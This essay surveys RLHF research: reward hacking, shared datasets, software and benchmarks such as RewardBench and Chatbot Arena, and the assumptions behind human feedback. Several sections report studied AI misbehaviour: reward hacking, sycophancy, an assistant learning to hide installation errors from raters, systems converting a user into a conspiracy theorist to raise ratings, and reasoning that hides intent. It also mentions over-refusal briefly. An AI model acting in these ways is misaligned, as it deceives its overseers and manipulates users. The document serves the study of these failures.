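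In MacDiarmid's experiment, the model kept hacking when the researchers told it that hacking was acceptable. An engineer who counts hacks would record no improvement, but an alignment researcher would see that most of the danger was gone. Conversely, if a team fixes a check after a model has learned to exploit it, the number of hacks may drop to zero while other bad behavior remains.

The disagreement doesn't neatly separate safety researchers from capabilities researchers. Amodei and colleagues included careful engineering among their remedies in 2016. Anthropic repairs faulty training tasks and also studies what models learn from them. Baldo and colleagues set out to build a practical fix and found that habits learned through reward hacking spread into reasoning that nobody had scored.

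Reward hacking still fits the definition of a boundary object fairly well. The loose version is stable enough for both safety and capabilities researchers to recognise, and each group has made stricter versions for its own purposes. Star also required people to move back and forth between the common version and the tailored ones, and Anthropic provides some evidence of this. Its alignment researchers took vulnerable tasks from ordinary training to run an experiment, and the company now tries to remove tasks that encourage misbehaviour. Elsewhere the evidence is weaker, and mostly shows researchers borrowing terms and formulas from one another's papers.

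The comparison with the Berkeley museum doesn't extend to decisions about what to do next. A trapper and a zoologist could disagree about evolution for years without damaging the specimens, but a company that has just patched a reward hack has to decide whether to release the model or retrain it from an earlier version, and the right choice depends on which view of reward hacking is correct.

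## Which datasets, benchmarks and software do both groups use?

Alignment and capabilities researchers can train on the same comparisons, run the same code and submit models to the same leaderboard even when they disagree about what reward hacking is. This sharing is fairly easy to trace because papers usually name the data they use. The six most important resources for human feedback research are two datasets, a software library, two benchmarks and a public leaderboard.

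### Two sets of comparisons

OpenAI's alignment team released the comparisons it had collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. A typical record contains a Reddit post, two summaries of it and a rater's choice. The team was preparing for tasks that people can't easily judge, but anyone can judge these summaries by reading the post. Rafailov's group at Stanford later used the comparisons to test DPO against another algorithm. That test didn't involve supervising harder tasks, but the data were just as useful for it.

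Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains about 170,000 pairs of replies from conversations with an AI assistant. People chose the more helpful reply in one part of the dataset and the more harmless reply in the other. Anthropic built it to train assistants that were both helpful and harmless. According to *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, its entry in the Indian government catalogue AIKosh, the dataset has an MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

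Because the dataset comes in two parts, users can take only the one they want. *Anthropic Helpfulness Base* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) lists only the helpfulness data as the source for its experiments. Meta instead used the harmlessness comparisons to train its safety reward model. *Anthropic HH dataset* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes the whole collection as "general-purpose", although the project was about RLHF and trustworthiness. The harmlessness part has kept its safety purpose best, because its labels are of little use to someone who doesn't care about harm.

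Anthropic's data also nearly meet Star's stricter test for a boundary object. Sharma's team at Anthropic made an annotated version of some of the pairs for its study of sycophancy, while other researchers kept using the public version.

### TRL: a rewrite of OpenAI's code

OpenAI released code for its 2019 system, and other programmers rewrote it. One result was Hugging Face's TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), a software library that dates from 2020. Its developers write in the documentation that their PPO code "largely follows the structure" in Ziegler's paper, and they credit their DPO code to the inventors of DPO.

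Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, has a copy of early instructions for a library that adjusts a model using a prompt, an answer and a reward supplied by the user. The example sets the reward to 1.0, but according to a comment it could be any reward, "such as human feedback or output from another model". The same code would therefore train a model to be honest or to sell products.

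By 2026 Hugging Face described TRL as a comprehensive library for post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Besides DPO, it offers group relative policy optimization, a method from DeepSeek that scores several answers to the same prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. The library now includes methods from OpenAI's alignment team, a university and a company working on mathematical reasoning.

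This is how a standardized package should spread. The code kept the procedure and let users choose the aim. The developers still cited Ziegler, so obliteration had not occurred among them, though others can run the software without reading the references.

It is harder to tell who uses TRL, because researchers often don't mention their software. Nathan Lambert, one of its listed authors, also worked on Tülu 3, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The same few people seem to have built much of the open tooling for RLHF, which is easy to overlook if we think of software as replacing the people who carry ideas between the two groups.

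### B-Pref: teachers who make mistakes

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) was designed as a common benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning. It uses programs as teachers because testing every new algorithm on real people would take too long. These teachers are irrational in various ways, unlike the 2017 team's program, which never made mistakes. The benchmark measures both how well an algorithm performs and how well it handles the teachers' irrationality.

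Suppose algorithm A scores 90 with a perfect teacher and 50 with one who picks the worse clip a fifth of the time, while algorithm B scores 80 and 75. A would score higher in a test with only the perfect teacher, but B is probably the better choice for learning from real people. Lee and colleagues also used B-Pref to study how to choose informative questions, a weak point of the 2017 method.

B-Pref was designed to measure progress in preference learning, but it should also interest alignment researchers because human error is a central worry in their field. All four of its authors were at Berkeley, and two of them, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, were among the most prolific authors in the "agent alignment" group on Kirchner's map. This connects the two fields but doesn't show that alignment teams ran the benchmark. A company training language models would have little reason to use its simulated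 control tasks.

### RewardBench and its successor

Before 2024, the only standard way to test a reward model was to train something with it. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark to measure how well reward models work and which values are embedded in them. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model passes a prompt if it scores the better answer higher. Some pairs contrast correct code with buggy code, and others test whether the model prefers a refusal when one is appropriate. Many of the chat examples come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, a similar test.

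High RewardBench scores soon stopped being a good guide to choosing a reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher scores tended to produce worse language models when used in training.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the task harder and used mostly new prompts from real users. Each prompt usually has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. The 1,865 prompts cover six areas:

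- factual accuracy (475 prompts);
- precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u" (160);
- mathematics (183);
- safety, where the correct answer declines a request that the others comply with (450);
- focus, or staying on the topic of the question (495);
- ties, where several answers are equally good (102).

For the first five areas, the score is the percentage of prompts on which the reward model ranks the correct answer first. The sixth area, Ties, needs a different rule because its prompts have several correct answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one and give the correct colours similar scores. If it gives red 5, green 4 and brown 1, it passes both parts of the test, because green leads brown by 3 points and trails red by only 1. If green scored 2, it would still beat brown, but by less than the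 gap between red and green, so the model would fail the second part. The final score is the unweighted average of the six areas.

These are some of the 2025 results, in per cent:

| Reward model or judge | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
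| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |
| Allen Institute's own model (70 billion) | 76.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 |

All 21 top models scored at least 88% on safety, but none scored above 67% on precise instructions. The safety part is easier than it sounds, because a reward model that always scored refusals higher would do very well on it. Such a model would be bad for training a chatbot, as Meta's experience with needless refusals shows.

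Malik and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark scores predict how well a reward model picks answers. They had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests, and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. This is high, but the sample ranged from very weak reward models to strong ones, which are easier to tell apart than the top ten.

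Scores predicted PPO results much less well. The team trained a model with each of 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO reached 60.3. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave results close to DPO's, as long as they suited the model being trained. When a reward model came from a different starting model or had learned from different kinds of prompts, results dropped sharply, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise engineers to copy a top model's recipe instead of downloading the model.

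Researchers were still using the benchmark in June 2026, sometimes in altered form. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests language models as judges, leaves out the ties and sets aside 500 prompts for developing instructions that help the judges. Scores on the remaining 1,263 prompts can't be compared directly with the averages in the table.

### How one score can serve different aims

Two groups can use RewardBench 2 without discussing why they want a good reward model, as long as both accept its labels for which answers are correct. A company building a mathematics tutor might choose Gemini 2.5 Pro from the table, while a team worried about dangerous requests might choose Skywork's model.

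A shared test also lets each group benefit from the other's work. If a capabilities team publishes a reward model that is better at spotting false statements, an alignment team can see the improvement on the test and use the model, whatever the first team's reasons for building it.

The cooperation depends on neither group examining the average score closely. Each area counts for one sixth of the total regardless of how many prompts it has, so one prompt about ties has almost five times the weight of one about focus. If a new reward model lost six points on safety and gained twelve on precise instructions, its average would rise by one point if its other scores stayed the same. That would count as progress on the leaderboard, though someone who wants reward models to reject harmful answers might call it a step backwards.

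### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Ren's team at the Center for AI Safety tested for this problem in *Safetywashing*. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capabilities improvements as safety improvements, and they wanted to detect it without relying on verbal arguments.

To build their capabilities score, they took the 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on test $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that test, the capabilities score is

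$$s_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12}B_{ij}\,w_j$$

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. Four models have ranks that differ by one place, so $\sum d_i^2=4$ and $\rho=1-24/120=0.8$, or 80%.

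| Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (preferences of an AI judge) | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (preferences of the public) | 62.1% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −66.8% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour on every row, so the more capable models were more sycophantic. Scores on the two preference benchmarks also correlated with the amount of computation used in training, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena.

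A test normally correlates more closely with a combined score than with another single test, so the 67.5% average between pairs of capabilities tests is too low a baseline for the two preference benchmarks. It makes both look like ordinary capabilities tests. If the combined score captures 70.8% of the variation, its typical correlation with each of the 12 tests is about 84% (the square root of 0.708), partly because the tests went into it. MT-Bench is close to that level, while Chatbot Arena is well below it at 62%. With only 26 models, the margin of error on Chatbot Arena's figure is very roughly 30% to 80%. The case against MT-Bench as a measure of safety is therefore stronger than the case against Chatbot Arena.

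A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still be useful for safety research. If a team trains the same starting model in two ways and raters prefer one version 60% of the time, differences in size or pretraining can't explain the result. Ren and colleagues accept a version of this argument for the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches actual outcomes. The score correlates 95.5% with accuracy across language models, but they say it may work well for comparing techniques on a single model.

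Ren and colleagues reply that researchers don't keep to rules like holding the model fixed. Early work on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for capabilities, but later work drifted away from them. Once a benchmark is popular, companies are under pressure to raise their scores in any way they can, and using a bigger model is often the easiest way. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the benchmark. Holding the model fixed is also an incomplete solution for human feedback, since raters may prefer one version of a model over another because it is more useful.

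The correlation test can show that a higher score for a new, more capable model isn't by itself evidence of safety progress. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Nor does a high correlation mean that the property a benchmark measures is unimportant, since models that understand instructions better may well cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues would say that such improvements will come anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should spend their time elsewhere.

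Later benchmarks focus more on how models behave under pressure. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 24 models in 904 scenarios involving matters such as honesty, manipulation and scheming. It finds a general alignment factor, meaning models that do well on one kind of behaviour tend to do well on others. Ren's capabilities score is based on a similar general factor, which raises the question of how far the two overlap.

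### The argument over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project to test models on open-ended requests, which multiple-choice exams don't cover. It uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn visitors' votes into scores. The project is now a company called Arena. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that the company's paid evaluation service has annualised revenue of $100 million.

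Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused the leaderboard of favouring large companies. They studied two million votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private models in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. A company could test several versions, publish the best one's score and keep quiet about the rest. Even if every version is equally good, the highest of several noisy scores will on average be too high:

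$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1,\ldots,\hat\beta_N)\big]>\mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

In this formula $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of version $k$, and $N$ is the number of versions tested.

The team tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

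LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company exploits that noise when it picks the luckiest of many scores. The main dispute is over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which can't both come from the same set-up. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions vary. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

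A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, while an 11-point lead means winning less than 52%. Even 11 points can matter when scores are close. In the early September 2026 ranking reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points and all of the top ten had at least 1,492. Eleven more points would move a model from 1,492 to within a point of third place.

Fresh votes remove luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version voters like best. LMArena regards this selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. But the rank can mislead people if the public version is different, as happened with Llama 4. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an experimental version reached second place with long, expressive answers full of emoji, and users then found the public version much plainer. Meta had labelled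 the ranked version as experimental, but many people assumed that its rank applied to the public one.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies with closed models received 61.4% of the data from votes. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the real leaderboard. That objection is fair, though Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena.

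Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models and felt they were shown too rarely, and Arena now earns money from evaluations. The operators did make some changes. Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treats scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and includes a public list of retired models. A company that gets a score before its model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. But companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw them, with no fixed limit on the number. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit and a ban on hiding scores.

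In October 2026 Arena added a separate ranking for alignment, which covers actions the user didn't ask for, statements credited to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models did best in the first results, with Claude Fable in ninth place. A month earlier a Claude Fable model had led the general ranking. The alignment results are preliminary and the two rankings may include different versions of Claude Fable, but the difference fits Ren's view that a model can win votes without being better aligned.

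### Which resources did both groups really use?

The table ranks the six resources by the strength of the evidence, starting with the strongest.

| Resource | Use in alignment research | Use in capabilities or product work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Anthropic studied sycophancy with them | Meta trained a reward model for Llama 2-Chat on them |
| Chatbot Arena | Researchers used its votes to study sycophancy | Companies test and promote models on it |
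| OpenAI's summary comparisons | OpenAI's alignment team made them to study human feedback | A Stanford group used them to develop DPO |
| RewardBench and RewardBench 2 | The makers of *RewardBench* wanted to learn which values reward models contain | Engineers can use them to choose reward models |
| TRL | Its PPO code follows work by OpenAI's safety researchers | It now offers general training methods |
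| B-Pref | Two authors have links to alignment research | Little sign of use |

Anthropic's comparisons are the strongest example of shared use because safety and capabilities researchers both worked directly with the same data. The evidence for Chatbot Arena is nearly as good, but alignment researchers mostly studied its votes, while companies tried to win them. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's summaries because the capabilities researchers who used them were academics, and a better training algorithm is only indirect evidence of use in products.

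TRL is probably used far more widely than its position suggests. A survey of the code released with alignment and capabilities papers could settle this fairly easily, since programs that use the library have to import it by name.

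## Which assumptions stop results from crossing?

Anyone who trains on Anthropic's comparisons or runs TRL also takes on assumptions about the people who chose between responses. A group that rejects one of those assumptions can still use the data and the code, but it can't safely rely on the results. Six assumptions matter most for human feedback, and researchers have challenged all of them. Differences in the groups' tasks, customers and budgets also partly explain why results don't cross.

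### One meaning of "alignment"

When OpenAI's team set out to align GPT-3 with its users, it mostly wanted the model to do what people asked. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, call this task reliability and distinguish it from two other things researchers mean by "alignment":

| Meaning | What has to be aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions |
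| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people really use them | An outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a very advanced system is optimising for | Aims that don't lead it to take control |

Takeover avoidance is the oldest of these meanings. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on advanced future systems, and other researchers began using it later.

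Readers go wrong when they apply a result about one meaning of "safety" to another. The contractors' preference for InstructGPT is good evidence of task reliability, but it is weak evidence about whether wide use of the model would spread misinformation, and almost no evidence about what a far more capable system would do with aims of its own.

Jha and colleagues also argue that progress in one sense can be a setback in another. Someone worried about misinformation wants a model to make up fewer facts, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object, because a model that knows more about the world and its own situation is better able to deceive its overseers. In a simpler case, a recommender system can get all the clicks its developers wanted and still make people addicted to it.

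One real conflict shows that these aims differ, but not how often researchers have to choose between them. Jha and colleagues leave open how often work to reduce made-up facts also increases abilities useful for scheming. They accept that some projects, such as filtering training data, can serve several aims with little downside.

The evidence is firmer that researchers leave unstated what they mean by alignment. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined 281 language-processing papers on the social side of alignment. When annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align, the most common label was "underspecified". One group of 75 papers, identified with the help of an algorithm, treated alignment as combining or optimising preferences. The annotators read only titles and abstracts, so some papers may define their target in the main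 text.

Shazeda Ahmed, who studied the culture of AI safety in 2024, later worked with Birhane and colleagues to annotate 94 papers on aligning AI with human values (*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, 2026). Most of the papers did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

A vague word can help groups cooperate, as "species" did at the Berkeley museum. Jha and colleagues want conferences to set up separate submission tracks and reviewer pools for different kinds of alignment. That would probably prevent some misreadings, but it would also give the groups fewer occasions to meet. (In support they cite *Mind the Gap!* as a study of citations, although it measured coauthorship.)

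### Errors as noise

Preference-learning and alignment researchers both tend to assume that people choose well on average and slip at random. The general form of this assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, says that a person picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c)\propto e^{\beta\,U(c)}$$

where $U(c)$ is the option's value to the person and $\beta$ now measures how reliably the person chooses. If $\beta$ is zero, choices are random, and if it is very large, they are nearly perfect. With two options and $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

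Suppose a correct but cautious answer is worth 2 to a rater and a confident wrong one is worth 1.5. If raters make only random errors, they pick the correct answer 62% of the time, and enough comparisons will show that it is better. But if confident writing also makes an answer seem one point better, the wrong answer seems worth 2.5, and raters pick the correct one only 38% of the time. Collecting more comparisons then reinforces the wrong ranking in the reward model.

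Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out when errors in human feedback are harmless. If the errors average zero, are independent, and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every option, a Bradley–Terry model will rank the options by their average value. A bias towards confident answers breaks the last condition because it affects some answers and not others.

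Psychologists have documented many human biases, including the effects of framing and the tendency to fear losses more than we value gains. Little of this work has reached reinforcement learning. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) say researchers use simple models of people mainly because such models make learning tractable. They also find that neuroscience is too detailed to be useful here and that psychologists often ask questions too broad to help an engineer decide what to build.

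B-Pref, the benchmark that uses programs as teachers, was a step towards more realistic errors. Lindner and El-Assady welcome it but point out that its errors are not based on research on cognitive biases or on human data. An algorithm that does well on B-Pref has therefore handled mistakes that programmers imagined, which may differ from those people make.

An obvious remedy is to learn people's biases from their behaviour, along with their preferences. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, with mixed results. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had shown the year before that the difficulty is partly one of principle. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or hate tea and choose as badly as possible. Their orders are the same either way, and a rule that favours the simpler explanation won't necessarily pick the sensible one.

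Some work has crossed anyway. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) shows that raters' choices depend on what they think the system can do. For example, a robot might be able to take a short path along a cliff or a longer path inland. A rater who expects it to steer perfectly will prefer the cliff path, but the robot may still steer badly after training and fall off.

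Students now learn about some of these problems too. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, challenges Luce's axiom with the example of a reviewer who thinks less of a paper after reading an exceptional one. The slides also suggest that tired and overloaded reviewers may lose out when a model ignores such effects.

### What raters can't see

In 2023 Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that a system can learn enough from unlimited comparisons to find the best policy, if people choose according to the Boltzmann formula. The proof assumes that raters see everything relevant that happened. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up usually hasn't read the web pages behind the answer, so the theorem doesn't apply to that feedback.

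*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an assistant that installs software. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can run the installation in a way that keeps error messages out of it. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6, and skipping the installation 0. A trusting rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, and a suspicious rater thinks the chance is 90%.

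| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs openly | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 2 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

Training on a trusting rater's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. It learns to disclose them only if the rater thinks silence is more than two-thirds likely to mean a hidden failure.

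Suspicious raters cause problems too. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious rater assumes the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to prove it did the work by producing long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole hour with an adviser going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

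They proved that these are the only two ways RLHF can go wrong in their setting, where what raters see depends only on what happened. If RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must lead raters to overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy, or sacrifice real value to avoid being underestimated, or both. The result also covers DPO.

To correct for what raters can't see, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact description of a simulated rater's beliefs. It then found the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater would mind that readiness.

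The 2017 team had already run into this problem when raters misread the movements of a simulated robot hand, so robotics and alignment researchers both had reason to care about it. But fixing it requires a precise account of what each rater believes, which would be hard for any company to write down for a real product.

### People who change

Most methods fit one reward function and treat it as fixed. That was reasonable for the robot doing backflips, because people's preferences about backflips don't change much in an hour, but it is less reasonable for an assistant that someone talks to every day for years.

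*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. If doing nothing earns zero, exposing Bob at every step gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +800 after ten. A system that maximises this total, judging each step by what Bob wants at the time, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

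The obvious fix, to keep using Bob's original preferences, doesn't help if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers collected his feedback. The system will then act to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help either, because Bob will say that he likes things as they are.

People's views change over time, and training methods differ in which view they optimize for. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems and TAMER use the person's view at each moment, while standard RLHF uses the view at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model trained with RLHF can therefore get a higher rating by changing the rater's mind, for example by flattering them or leaving something out.

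Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because it doesn't account for the loss of trust that follows. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that the system may do nothing. One of their proposals allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as inaction. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is inaction.

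Alignment researchers have taken up the criticism more readily than any solution. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) still describes deployed models as optimising for a static snapshot of preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates preferences, so a user may be satisfied because the system respected their preferences or because it changed them.

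### One score for many people

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks students whether its college-advice chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other information, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

Suppose 80% of students are well off and lose 1 point by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points on average but loses 80% of comparisons, because a comparison records which option someone chose, not how much the choice mattered to them.

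The students' income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. They proved that when comparisons involve hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data. Raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do in some elections.

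A reward model can give each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when raters seem to be applying different standards. Engineers can then judge an answer by the low end of its range. Researchers tested this remedy on Anthropic's comparisons, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

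| Training data and scoring | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, no extra caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the caution, since using the range of scores without it made results slightly worse. Meta handled the same conflict more simply by training separate models for helpfulness and safety. Separate models work only when engineers know what divides the raters, whereas the range of scores can reveal a division that nobody recorded.

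More work has crossed over on this assumption than on most of the others, perhaps because economists and voting theorists already had suitable tools. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents RLHF as an economics problem and discusses the proof that links reward models to a voting rule. It also warns that some of the proposed alternatives have appeared only in preprints and aren't settled practice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) builds on the same research and treats several goals, such as limiting harm and discouraging false answers, as versions of one optimisation problem.

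The papers that criticize these assumptions often share authors. Foote, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan worked on both Lang's paper and Carroll's, and Siththaranjan also worked on Carroll's. Russell and Dragan also helped develop the preference-learning methods being criticized. If Burt is right about brokers, ideas should travel this way, but the overlap means we shouldn't count the papers as independent assessments.

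### Work that people can't check

Meta's argument that a chatbot can learn to write better than its annotators fails if the chatbot produces work they can't judge. A complete log would have shown the rater the hidden error messages, but a rater can have all 200 pages of a proof and still not know whether it is right. *What Is AI Safety?* says that direct supervision will become impractical, and for some tasks impossible, if models keep improving. It will also become harder to tell whether supervision has removed an unwanted behaviour.

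Debate is one proposed solution. The person judges whether one AI system's defence of an answer held up against another's attacks, instead of checking the whole answer. This assumes that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, an empirical claim that may hold for some subjects and not others.

People already miss important things, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update in 2025 and Anthropic with its pre-release audits in 2026. Jha and colleagues also cite a 2025 warning by Bowen Baker and colleagues that training a model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable can teach it to hide its intent.

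None of these cases quite tests the sixth assumption, because the evaluators might have caught the problem if they had looked in the right place. In a direct test, people would judge a model's answers to very hard questions whose solutions the researchers know, both before and after the model was trained on those judgements. If training makes the answers more convincing but no more accurate, the assumption has failed. Lang and colleagues point to 2024 experiments in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators were short of time or couldn't see everything.

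Companies often adopted unit tests and AI judges for other reasons, but these also help when people can't check the work. Ahmed and colleagues worry that replacing human annotators with AI judges could leave people with fewer ways to contest a model's values. Sophie Bridgers argues in an Alignment Forum comment that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. On this view, a computer may be able to determine whether a proof is valid, but determining whether an action is desirable will always require some human input.

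### Are preferences the right target?

Better raters and better models of their mistakes would still leave the question of why a system should satisfy preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, attack four ideas that they think most alignment research takes for granted:

- people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function;
- a rational agent maximises expected utility;
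- a system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences;
- a system aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences.

Some researchers argue that people work out their preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose. Sometimes a person can't rank two options because they involve values with no common scale, such as a career and a friendship, but a reward function still has to give each option a number.

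Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' most interesting argument is that raters make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, which assess an answer against a standard. OpenAI asked contractors how well an answer followed instructions, and a contractor could reply honestly without wanting the answer for any purpose. If this is right, RLHF already teaches models to meet a standard, and researchers have misdescribed it as satisfying preferences.

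One proposal is that a general-purpose assistant should follow an explicit standard, the norms of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories. A system that combines preferences would supply the stories, but an agreed standard might give copyright holders a veto.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators might have. They might extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority over what the system should do. In the Pell Grant example, a designer who holds the first view can overrule the majority of annotators for misunderstanding the instructions. On the second view, the designer should ask who knows most about student aid. On the third, the majority's wishes carry weight even if the designer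 dislikes them, and the dispute is over who gets a vote.

Few people now defend raw preferences as the final goal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal through their choices are not enough, because those preferences can be misinformed or harmful. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers using the preferences people would have if they were informed and reasoned well. Using these preferences would correct many mistakes, but a person who is informed and reasons well can still want to hurt someone.

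Preferences are easier to defend as a working target. *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) draws on a debate in political philosophy over whether reformers need a theory of perfect justice. A legislature can abolish child labour without one. Pattison thinks RLHF works the same way, by comparing the available options, reducing harm and revising the result. In a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison argues that RLHF's lack of fixed principles is therefore a strength.

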